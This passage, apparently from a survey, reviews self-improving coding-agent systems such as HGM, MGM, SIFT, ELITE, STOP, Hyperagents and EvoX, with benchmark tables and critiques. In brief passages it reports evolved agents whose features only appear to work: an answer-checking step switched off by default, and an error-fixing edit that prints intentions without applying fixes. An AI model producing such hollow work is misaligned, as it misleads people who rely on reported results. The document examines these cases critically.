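| A1 | A | 8 of 20 | 40% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
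| A2 | A | 7 of 20 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| B | start | 9 of 20 | 45% | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| B1 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |

A has the highest score, but both its children score much lower. Both of B's children score higher than B. SICA would modify A again, while HGM would usually choose B or one of its children.

CMP is defined by the best agent in a clade, but the estimate uses an average. B's clade contains everything in B1's, so B's true CMP can't be lower than B1's, yet the estimate puts B below its own children. HGM reduces this problem by giving most of its tests to agents that are doing well, which pulls the average towards the best members of the clade.

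### Choosing by Thompson sampling

HGM doesn't simply take the agent with the highest estimate, because an estimate based on a few tests may be wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance promising options against uncertain ones. For every agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

with passes and failures counted over the agent's clade. It then modifies the agent with the highest number. If a clade has few tests, its numbers vary widely, so it sometimes wins even with a mediocre average. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, so the choice becomes less random towards the end.

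In the example, B's number beats A's about 77% of the time when τ is 1. With the same results and half the budget left, this rises to about 85%. If HGM used each agent's own results instead, A's number would beat B's more than 80% of the time.

HGM also decides separately when to modify an agent and when to test one. The DGM immediately runs each new agent on a batch of tasks, even if the agent fails every one. HGM runs one agent on one task at a time, choosing the agent by a similar draw based only on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of fewer than 15 tests each.

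Results from so few tests can be misleading. Wang and colleagues noticed that easy tasks tend to finish first, so many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but that is over three times as many as an agent gets on average. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, add that HGM picks tasks at random, so an agent can look good just because it was given easy ones.

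### What the theorem assumes and proves

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the exact CMP of every agent could implement a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The theorem applies to a simplified setting:

- Only the score of the final agent counts.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
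- The budget is known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.
- Proofs cost nothing, and the machine has complete knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the machine chooses whether to modify a parent or its child next. It can't return to an agent outside the chosen agent's clade, so the value of choosing an agent is that agent's CMP, the expected score of the final agent its clade produces. Comparing the two CMPs leads to the same choice as a proof would, with ties going to the parent.

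The proof is short because the assumptions remove most of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build. Schmidhuber's design has to account for the time it spends searching for proofs, and it has to collect all its rewards in a single run. The theorem also applies only to the exact CMP and doesn't show that a pooled pass rate comes close to it, so it doesn't guarantee how well HGM works.

### Results against the DGM and SICA

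Wang and colleagues gave each method the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two open Qwen models filled these roles.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
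| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM beat the DGM on SWE-bench by 34 tasks to 32, which could easily be chance. The difference in computing time is much clearer, with the DGM using 2.4 times as much as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as much on Polyglot. Both methods were allowed 800 tests, so fewer tests can't explain the saving. HGM modifies and tests many agents at once without waiting for a batch to finish, so it leaves fewer processors idle.

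A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score of an agent with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. SWE-agent, a leading hand-built agent, scored 39.6% on those new tasks with the same model.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing attempts

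HGM changes which agent is modified, but the model still writes each modification after reading a single failed attempt. The archive contains far more evidence, including attempts by different agents at the same task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) has pairs of agents share their past edits and task logs when they produce the next pair. This method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a DGM-style search that produced a similar number of agents.

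The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents and adds two kinds of modification. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names all three after ideas from genetics.

| Modification | What the agent reads before editing its own code |
|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | one of its own failed attempts, as in HGM |
| Reaction-norm mutation | its own attempts at two different tasks, at least one of them a failure |
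| Cross-lineage hybridization | its own failed attempt and an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line |

In hybridization, the agent works out what the other agent did differently and builds its own version instead of copying the other agent's code. If both agents failed, MGM edits the one from the better lineage. MGM prioritizes testing agents on tasks that another agent has already failed, which creates more opportunities for comparison. The comparisons reuse old attempts, so they need no extra tests.

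Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. An agent has many parts, each right or wrong, and it solves a task only if every part the task needs is right. Suppose a failed task needs parts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only part 3 is wrong. Choosing one of the four at random to repair has a 25% chance of being correct. If a second failed task needs parts 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must be in part 3 or 4, and the chance rises to 50%. Another agent's success on the same task can also rule out parts.

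The proof that comparison helps in this model assumes that the comparison is sound, for instance that the two failures share a cause. In simulations where comparisons did not make repairs more likely to succeed, MGM did no better than HGM. The model therefore shows how comparison could help, but only experiments can show whether language models use comparison well.

In those experiments, HGM and MGM were each allowed 200 tests and 24 modifications, using the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The two methods took similar amounts of time. Liu and colleagues also took the agents evolved on Polyglot and tested them on two benchmarks that the search had not used.

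| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolution on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolution on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Chance in the test alone can't easily explain MGM's 15-point lead over HGM on Polyglot, but a gain this large appeared only when MGM used both kinds of comparison. It scored 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, about as well as HGM, which uses neither. The two may complement each other, or the full run may have been lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs.

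### Ranking agents by reading their code

Testing is still the main expense in these searches. SIFT, a system built by Fu and colleagues, reduces it by having a language model compare agents before their tests are complete. The language model reads the code of two agents and picks the better one, without seeing any tasks or results. A statistical model then ranks the agents from these comparisons, much as chess ratings rank players, and SIFT combines the ranking with test scores to choose parents. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas testing one agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6.

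The judge predicted Polyglot accuracy fairly well. Across 50 agents, the rank correlation between its ranking and their actual accuracy was 0.68 when it read complete files and 0.40 when it read only the sequence of edits.

On TerminalBench, a set of long tasks in a command-line terminal, the judge's ranking predicted performance on the full benchmark better than the search scores did. The agent with the best search score solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search but 28.1% of the full benchmark, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge ranked first solved 18 of 50 during the search and 36.7% of the full benchmark. The judge had detected from the code that the top search scorer's main new feature, an answer-checking step, was switched off by default.

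HGM produced a similar case. Wang and colleagues present one of its edits, meant to fix errors automatically, as an interesting discovery, but the code mostly writes messages about what it "would attempt" and applies none of the fixes. Careful reading of the code can reveal that a feature does nothing, which a test score can't show.

SIFT uses the same judge throughout a search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead evolves a code reviewer alongside the agents. Its best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator.

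### Choosing changes without running the benchmark

Ren, Rong and colleagues call their evaluation-free method ELITE. Each generation has five steps:

1. Propose. A language model reads the current agent's code and lists seven limitations, with a fix for each.
2. Implement. Seven copies of the agent each receive one fix.
3. Check. Scripts discard any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files it shouldn't.
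4. Integrate. The model reads a summary of every remaining copy and the full edits of one to three of them. It then writes a single new agent that combines the compatible features.
5. Accept. Scripts run the new agent through a few simple situations. If it fails, the old agent stays.

In one generation, a copy learned to report whether a command had succeeded, but it timed out on long output. Another copy could read long output but didn't report success or failure. The integrated agent did both, returning all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct exit code.

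Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten generations and compared it with the DGM and HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model. The scores are averages of three runs.

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
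| Benchmark tests during the search | | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so their scores on those tasks are probably inflated. They gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, although Zhang and colleagues had found that the DGM's edits carried over well from SWE-bench to Polyglot. ELITE improved on all three benchmarks without using results from any of them. Cost is a more informative comparison than hours, because the DGM modified one agent at a time while ELITE could work on seven at once.

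Benchmark tests still help on the tasks they cover. When Ren and colleagues replaced the integration step with a test of all seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%. They ran this version only once, and it scored 70.0% and 62.0% on the other two benchmarks, lower than ELITE. With a different base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind the DGM on SWE-bench Pro, 45.6% to 50.0%, but again did best on the other two.

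ELITE also improved mini-SWE-agent with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The starting score on SWE-bench Verified is surprisingly low, since Vals AI reports 97.0% for the older Claude Opus 5 in the same scaffold on the full benchmark. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fixing problems with this setup.

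### Less blind, or only cheaper?

HGM searches with less compute and chooses better which agents to modify, but it doesn't make the individual changes less blind, because it can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one before testing it. Its estimates come from tests that earlier agents have already taken. MGM acts on the edits themselves. If its gains hold up in more runs, its proposals are less blind because the model locates faults more accurately before it changes anything.

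SIFT and ELITE both predict which changes will be useful before any benchmark test, so they don't rely on testing alone to choose changes. Six of the seven copies behind ELITE's first accepted agent raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60% to between 76.7% and 83.3% before any selection by score, which a blind search would rarely achieve. The seventh copy scored 3.3%.

However, useful changes were easy to predict in this task. The starting agent had the same crude editor as the DGM's starting agent, and a model with knowledge of how good coding agents work can identify what is missing. The first accepted agent reached 81.7%, and the remaining generations of that run added only 5 points. Two of the later agents that ELITE accepted scored lower than the agents they replaced, which ELITE could not detect without benchmark tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that once the obvious faults are fixed,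 further progress will depend more on how agents behave during tasks, which is difficult to predict from code alone.

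## The Self-Taught Optimizer and Hyperagents: rewriting the improvement procedure

Most of the systems described so far keep part of the improver fixed. Promptbreeder could not edit the instruction for rewriting its mutation-prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could not edit the step that decides what to change. The Self-Taught Optimizer and Hyperagents remove more of these limits by making the improver a program that the loop can rewrite. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to a 1987 work by Schmidhuber, in which evolution could act on learning procedures as well as on the solutions they produce. Language models have made the idea much easier to try because they can write a working improver as ordinary code.

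### An improver, its utility and its meta-utility

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short Python program that they called an improver. It takes a solution s, which is a piece of code for some task, a utility u, which scores solutions, and a language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L),

which should score higher than s. The starting version, or seed improver, asks the model for several improved versions of s, scores them and returns the best. The prompt includes a description of the utility, often its source code.

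A good improver raises scores on many tasks. If D is a set of training tasks, each with its own utility and starting solution, the improver's meta-utility is the average score of the solutions it returns:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

The improver is itself a piece of code, and the meta-utility scores it. The improver can therefore take its own code as the solution to work on:

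Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Only the improver carries over from one round to the next. The solutions it writes along the way serve to score it.

### One round of self-application

The main training task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some positions in a ten-bit string, and the string's label shows whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A few labels are wrong. A solution is a program that learns from labelled strings and predicts the true labels of new ones.

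One round goes as follows:

1. The seed improver takes its own code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score. It sends GPT-4 the code and a description of the score, and asks for better versions.
2. GPT-4 writes several new improvers.
3. The meta-utility tests each of them. The new improver gets five copies of a simple parity program and calls GPT-4 to improve each copy. The utility runs the resulting programs on 20 parity problems, and their average accuracy is the new improver's score.
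4. The seed returns the improver with the highest score. In the next round, that improver rewrites its own code.

GPT-4 receives no information about parity in the first step, because the improver's code contains only placeholders for the task and solution. It therefore has to improve the general procedure and can't add tricks for parity. The method requires a lot of computation because scoring one improver takes several complete attempts at improving a program.

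Across five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on new parity problems started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a single run can still get worse, by chance or because an improver that writes better parity programs may not be better at rewriting improvers.

### The strategies that GPT-4 wrote

The seed improver makes its requests and picks the best answer. GPT-4 replaced this with several kinds of search.

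| Strategy | What the rewritten improver does |
|---|---|
| Beam search | keeps the best few solutions and tries to improve each of them |
| Genetic algorithm | mutates solutions and combines them |
| Improvement by parts | splits a program into functions and works on them one by one |
| Simulated annealing | sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less often as the search goes on |
| Changing temperature | asks for more varied answers early on and more conservative ones as the budget runs out |
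| Bandit search | divides its tests among the candidates to find the best one despite noisy scores |

Beam search was the algorithm GPT-4 used most often. This GPT-4 version's training data ended in September 2021, before researchers published most of the comparable scaffolds for language models. But the underlying methods are much older, so GPT-4 was applying familiar algorithms to a new problem. Some of its attempts made no sense. For example, many of its genetic algorithms changed random characters or lines.

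After ten rounds of rewriting, one run produced an improver that was in effect a small search procedure. It kept its three best solutions, mixed cautious requests with more adventurous ones, and adjusted the mix based on which kind had recently worked better.

### Weaker models made the improver worse

The same procedure failed with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Average scores fell from round to round, and only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3%. Its ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often wrong or too simple.

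The difference arose at the second level, where the program to improve was the improver itself and GPT-3.5 failed. On the task, the seed improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious parity programs that ran out of time. In one case, GPT-3.5 proposed replacing bits of text at random in a few lines of code, which did little damage to a short parity program but broke the longer improver.

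A model therefore has to be good enough that its rewrites help more often than they harm, or the errors accumulate. The Self-Taught Optimizer is especially vulnerable because it keeps one improver at a time. An archive like the DGM's would limit the damage. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was good enough for these small tasks, and current models are far better programmers.

### The evolved improver on new tasks

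Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds of training on noisy parity and applied it, unchanged, to five other tasks. The table shows the average score of the solutions.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
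| 3-SAT (satisfying logical formulas) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is direct evidence of a better improver, since both versions started from the same solutions and used the same model. It doesn't show whether the evolved procedure used a better strategy or just made more requests. A handwritten improver that repeated its requests until the budget ran out scored 64.2% on noisy parity, about three points above the seed, so some of the evolved improver's advantage could also come from repetition. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a later finding that automatic scaffold evolution doesn't consistently beat using more computation on each task when both have the same budget.

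The experiment also lacks a control in which the seed improver makes every rewrite, as in the DGM's fixed-improver baseline. The newest improver did the rewriting in every round. Comparing the two would have shown how much the improver's own progress contributed.

### Hyperagents: two agents in one program

The DGM relies on coding skill both to solve the test tasks and to edit the agent. Outside programming, the two jobs require different skills. *Hyperagents*, which researchers at Meta and several universities released in March 2026 and revised in November, gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poems without getting better at editing its own code.

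The system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), combines a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits code, in a single program called a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. This avoids the need for a third agent to improve the meta agent, a fourth to improve the third, and so on.

The starting hyperagent is simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a bash tool, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction, "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the code's location. It can also access the results of earlier tests and the number of iterations left.

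The archive works as in the DGM, but the parent's own meta agent both decides what to change and makes the edit. The evaluator then scores the edited copy's task agent. DGM-H chooses parents by the same rule as the DGM, except that it compares each score with the average of the three best scores so far instead of a fixed midpoint of 50%, so the standard rises as the agents improve.

The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, control flow and the number of model calls, but not the base model, the evaluator, the test tasks, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

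### The domains and the baselines

The researchers used four domains. For coding, they used the Polyglot benchmark from the DGM experiments. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. The training task was to write a reward that makes the robot walk forward, and the held-out test task was to write one that makes it raise its body as high as possible. The researchers left the fourth domain, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, out of the first searches so that they could later use it to test whether an evolved meta agent works on something new.

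Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in every domain except coding, where DGM-H used the same models as the DGM. Each method was run five times, and paper review and robotics shared a run of 100 iterations. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
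| Fixed meta agent: the starting version makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive: the newest agent is always the parent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customized by hand for each domain | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing handmade solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

DGM-H significantly beat the fixed meta agent, the version without an archive, and the original DGM, but its lead over the customized DGM could be due to chance.

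The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that accepted 99% of papers scored 0.49, so producing valid answers would alone account for about two-thirds of the gain.

The robotics result is easier to interpret. A reward based only on height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To do better, the robot has to jump, which means lowering its body first. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while the customized DGM's agents often got no further than rewards that led to standing.

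DGM-H had no advantage in coding, a task the original DGM already suits. On the 50 tasks used in the search, DGM-H rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, while the DGM reached 38.0%. On the full benchmark, DGM-H scored 26.7% and the DGM scored 30.7%.

### What the meta agents changed

Some changes improved only the task agent. In paper review, an early version told the model to be a "rigorous and critical" reviewer, which proved unreliable. A later version replaced this with a checklist of weaknesses and fixed rules for the decision. In robotics, the largest improvement came from a list of the simulator's valid variables, which stopped the agent from writing rewards that used nonexistent ones.

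Other changes affected how later edits were made:

- Code that collects earlier test results and puts a summary in the meta agent's instruction.
- A record of scores over many generations, with a calculation of whether they are rising.
- A memory file with conclusions and plans, such as combining one version's strictness with another's balance.
- A warning when an agent gives nearly the same answer every time. After one such warning, the agent that accepted 99% of papers became more balanced, and its accuracy rose to 63%.
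- Different advice for different stages, with large redesigns early and small, safe changes near the end.

Nobody asked for these features, but an engineer would probably have added them first too, because the original instruction stated no goal and didn't tell the meta agent to read the test results. The fixed meta agent's poor score fits this explanation. In 100 iterations it usually failed even to correct the answer format, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet could certainly have done so if asked. DGM-H therefore shows that a loop can repair a very poor improver. The comparison with the customized DGM, whose instructions people wrote carefully, is much weaker evidence that a loop can surpass a good one.

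The evolved memory also has limits. *MetaShare* (2026), which proposes a successor, points out that the archive scores a whole agent rather than the particular mechanism that changed. An agent's note about a failed idea passes only to its descendants, so a meta agent in another line may try the same idea again.

### Moving an evolved improver to a new domain

A higher task score can come from a better task agent, a better meta agent or both. The researchers separated them with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent M, give it a starting task agent A, and let it produce up to k new task agents:

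imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of A.

They used k = 50 and olympiad grading, which none of the agents had encountered. From each of the five earlier DGM-H runs they took one hyperagent, chosen by how much its descendants had improved on it:

G(i) = average over all descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d,

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. A child that scores 0.10 higher than i contributes 0.060 and a grandchild with the same score contributes 0.036, so the measure favours agents that lead to improvements quickly. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade scores, it judges an agent by its descendants.

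They then moved either the whole hyperagent or only one half of it to the new domain. When they moved one half, they paired it with the starting version of the other half.

| What they transferred | Imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
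| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Comparing the first and third rows directly tests whether the evolved improver is better, because the task agent and the number of attempts are the same and only the improver differs. Every evolved meta agent scored higher than every run with the starting one. If the two were equally good, the five highest scores would all fall in the evolved group only once in 252 times. The evolved meta agents came from five separate searches, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

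Agents from the customized DGM gained nothing in the same domain, with a median imp@50 of 0.0. The paper attributes this to the agents' reliance on instructions that people had written for the earlier domains.

The size of the gain again calls for caution, because the starting task agent again scored zero for using the wrong format. An improver that only read the error and corrected the format would have achieved much of the 0.62. The evolved meta agents also had equal iterations but not necessarily equal computation, since an agent can make more model calls within an iteration. Still, the median score with both halves transferred was 0.630, close to the 0.670 that ProofAutoGrader, a grader built by specialists, scored on the same test.

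### A head start in a later run

In a second experiment, the transferred hyperagents continued editing themselves. After 200 iterations on olympiad grading, they reached a median of 0.640 (confidence interval 0.550–0.720), while runs from the simple starting hyperagent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The intervals largely overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Together with the 50-iteration test, this suggests that an evolved improver mainly saves time. The ordinary hyperagent failed when its meta agent was frozen but nearly caught up when it could edit the meta agent, presumably because it found similar features on its own. These scores do not show that the inherited improver could reach a level that the ordinary one could not.

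One of the transferred meta agents also improved an existing grader, ProofAutoGrader, raising its test score from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full grading benchmark, the score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mostly because the new grader gave partial credit more often.

### Permission to change the improver

A self-improvement loop may leave its improver unchanged even when allowed to modify it. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran Hyperagents on the Combat task and classified the 80 proposed changes that were kept. None concerned the meta agent; all went into the task side and the harness, the code that runs the agent. Hyperagents still scored 1.433 on held-out cases, outscoring two versions of a related system, HyperDSH, one of which explicitly allows changes to the improver.

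HyperDSH benefited from changes to its improver, although a different system did better without them. Starting from DeepSeek's harness, HyperDSH scored 1.326 when the improver could evolve and 1.207 when it stayed fixed. In the versions that allowed such changes, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the kept proposals were about the improver.

People usually also set the rule for choosing parents. In a separate experiment, DGM-H started with random selection and could rewrite the rule. All five runs soon arrived at a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard formula that adds a bonus for agents the search has seldom used. Averaged over paper review and robotics, the median score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the evolved rule and 0.532 with the handmade one. The differences are not statistically significant, and there is no evidence that the loop found a better rule than its designers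 did.

### EvoX: rewriting the search strategy during a run

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) concentrates on this part of the improver. It evolves programs, much as AlphaEvolve does, and a second loop evolves the search strategy. A strategy is a piece of Python code that chooses the parent and the other programs to include in the prompt. It also requests a small refinement or a structural redesign, or leaves the type of edit to the model.

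Each run of 100 candidates begins with random choices. After every window of W = 10 candidates, EvoX compares the best score at the end with the best at the start and gives the current strategy a score of

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W.

The logarithm gives more weight to gains from a higher starting point, which are usually harder to achieve. A gain of 0.05 counts about 30% more when it starts from 0.7 than from 0.5. If the gain falls below a threshold, GPT-5 reads the earlier strategies with their scores and a summary of the current programs, then writes a new strategy. The programs found so far remain available.

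One task was to write a filter for a noisy signal, balancing accuracy, smoothness, delay and false alarms. Random choices added 0.03 to the score, and refining only the best programs added 0.01. The third strategy added 0.12 by showing the model a mix of programs that were strong on different goals, such as a smooth but slow filter and a fast one. Later strategies favoured neglected programs and bold redesigns, then small refinements, bringing the final score to 0.743. A run that chose at random throughout finished about a quarter lower.

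Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks. On 172 difficult programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three systems with fixed strategies. Plain random selection is the most informative baseline because EvoX starts with it. In the appendix results for 14 mathematical and systems tasks, each run with two language models, EvoX had a better average than random selection in 26 of 28 comparisons, though many of the margins were small. Random selection also beat OpenEvolve, an open-source system with a fixed strategy, on five of the six systems tasks with GPT-5, so some handmade strategies were easy to beat.

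Changes of strategy mattered more on some tasks than on others. In a run on packing circles into a square, the opening random strategy supplied 0.59 of the total gain of 0.64. Late gains may not need a new strategy. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of four systems, including EvoX. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust the numbers in them, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the full run's best score.

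EvoX is less self-referential than Hyperagents because its strategy-writing model, that model's prompt and the formula for J never change, and each new task starts again from random selection. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that runs experiments on training a small language model. An outer loop wrote new search methods for the agent, which then achieved about five times the improvement it had achieved without the outer loop. Qu and Lu suggest also using those methods to improve the outer loop itself, but they did not test this.

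### A better improver or only a better task agent

| Result | Separate test of the improver | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer on five new tasks | yes, from the same starting solutions | a better improver of programs, perhaps partly through more attempts |
| Hyperagents, meta agent moved to olympiad grading | yes, from the same task agent | a better improver, though the original was very poor |
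| Hyperagents, 200 further iterations on olympiad grading | yes, but the difference could be chance | no clear lasting advantage |
| Hyperagents on paper review and robotics | only the comparison with a fixed meta agent | better task agents and, indirectly, a better improver |
| Hyperagents on Polyglot | no | a better task agent |
| Hyperagents on Combat | no, and the meta agent did not change | only a better task agent and harness |
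| EvoX compared with random selection | yes, within each task | a better search strategy for that task |

The two transfer experiments are the best evidence that a loop has improved its own improver. Both measured how well the new improver improves ordinary programs or task agents. Recursion also requires the new improver to be better at rewriting improvers, which neither experiment tested separately. One could test this by giving an early and a late improver the same third improver to rewrite, with the same computing budget, and comparing how well the two rewritten versions perform on new tasks.

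## Searches over systems code, training recipes and model weights

The Self-Taught Optimizer and Hyperagents rewrite an improver's code but keep its base model frozen. Other searches change the software that runs a model, the script that trains it, or its weights. Testing such a change can take from about a minute in a simulator to the months needed to train a frontier model.

### Placing experts on GPUs

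Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, and some receive far more tokens than others, so some GPUs are overloaded while others are idle. Operators rebalance the load as requests change by making extra copies of the busiest experts and choosing a GPU for each copy.

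Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to search for a better rebalancing program. Each candidate's score gave equal weight to how evenly it spread the load and how quickly it finished. The evaluator was a 168-line simulator that replayed changes in load from a set of chatbot conversations and a set of school maths problems.

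The search started from a published DeepSeek program that sorts the experts from busiest to least busy and assigns each one to the GPU with the lightest load so far. The program took 540 milliseconds because it assigns the experts one at a time in a slow Python loop. An unpublished program from a frontier lab took 19.6 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well by assigning the experts to GPUs in zigzag order.

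Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The zigzag assigns the first four to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the last four to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each GPU ends up with a load of 9. The program can compute the whole pattern without a loop.

OpenEvolve also found the zigzag, and its final program took 3.7 milliseconds with the same balance. That is about five times as fast as the lab's program, although a summary table in the paper lists a twofold speedup. The search took 300 iterations and about five hours, and cost less than $10. The Gemini models that wrote the changes had probably never seen the lab's program, but the zigzag is a familiar idea that sports leagues use when teams pick players.

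The zigzag brought no gain when it first appeared, and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only after the search applied it to several stages of the rebalancing.

The practical saving is probably much smaller than the speedup. All three programs had a balance of 0.66, so the average GPU had 66% as much work as the busiest one. If the others have to wait for the busiest, about a third of the computing capacity goes unused. The search shortened the rebalancing but didn't reduce this waste. If an operator rebalanced every ten seconds and the GPUs stopped each time, replacing the lab's program would save 0.16% of running time, and replacing DeepSeek's would save 5.4%.

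Cheng and colleagues tried ten other tasks, including several more on AI systems. One search found a way to assign models to GPUs that costs 18.5% less than a published method. The search took 40 minutes and cost at most $5. A search for a better way to compress a model's weights failed. The method it found shrank the weights to about the same size as the existing method did, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 14.2% worse.

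These costs leave out the hours or days people spent writing the prompts and evaluators. They are also low because most of the tests used simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. The speedups still need to be confirmed on real hardware.

### Autoresearch: five-minute training runs

Nobody has a reliable simulator for training a language model, so a search over training recipes has to train real models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, limited the compute this takes in autoresearch, which he released in March 2026. A coding agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result improves (Karpathy, 2026).

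The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on. A lower score is better. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, points out that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare different architectures fairly. The time limit allows about 12 experiments an hour.

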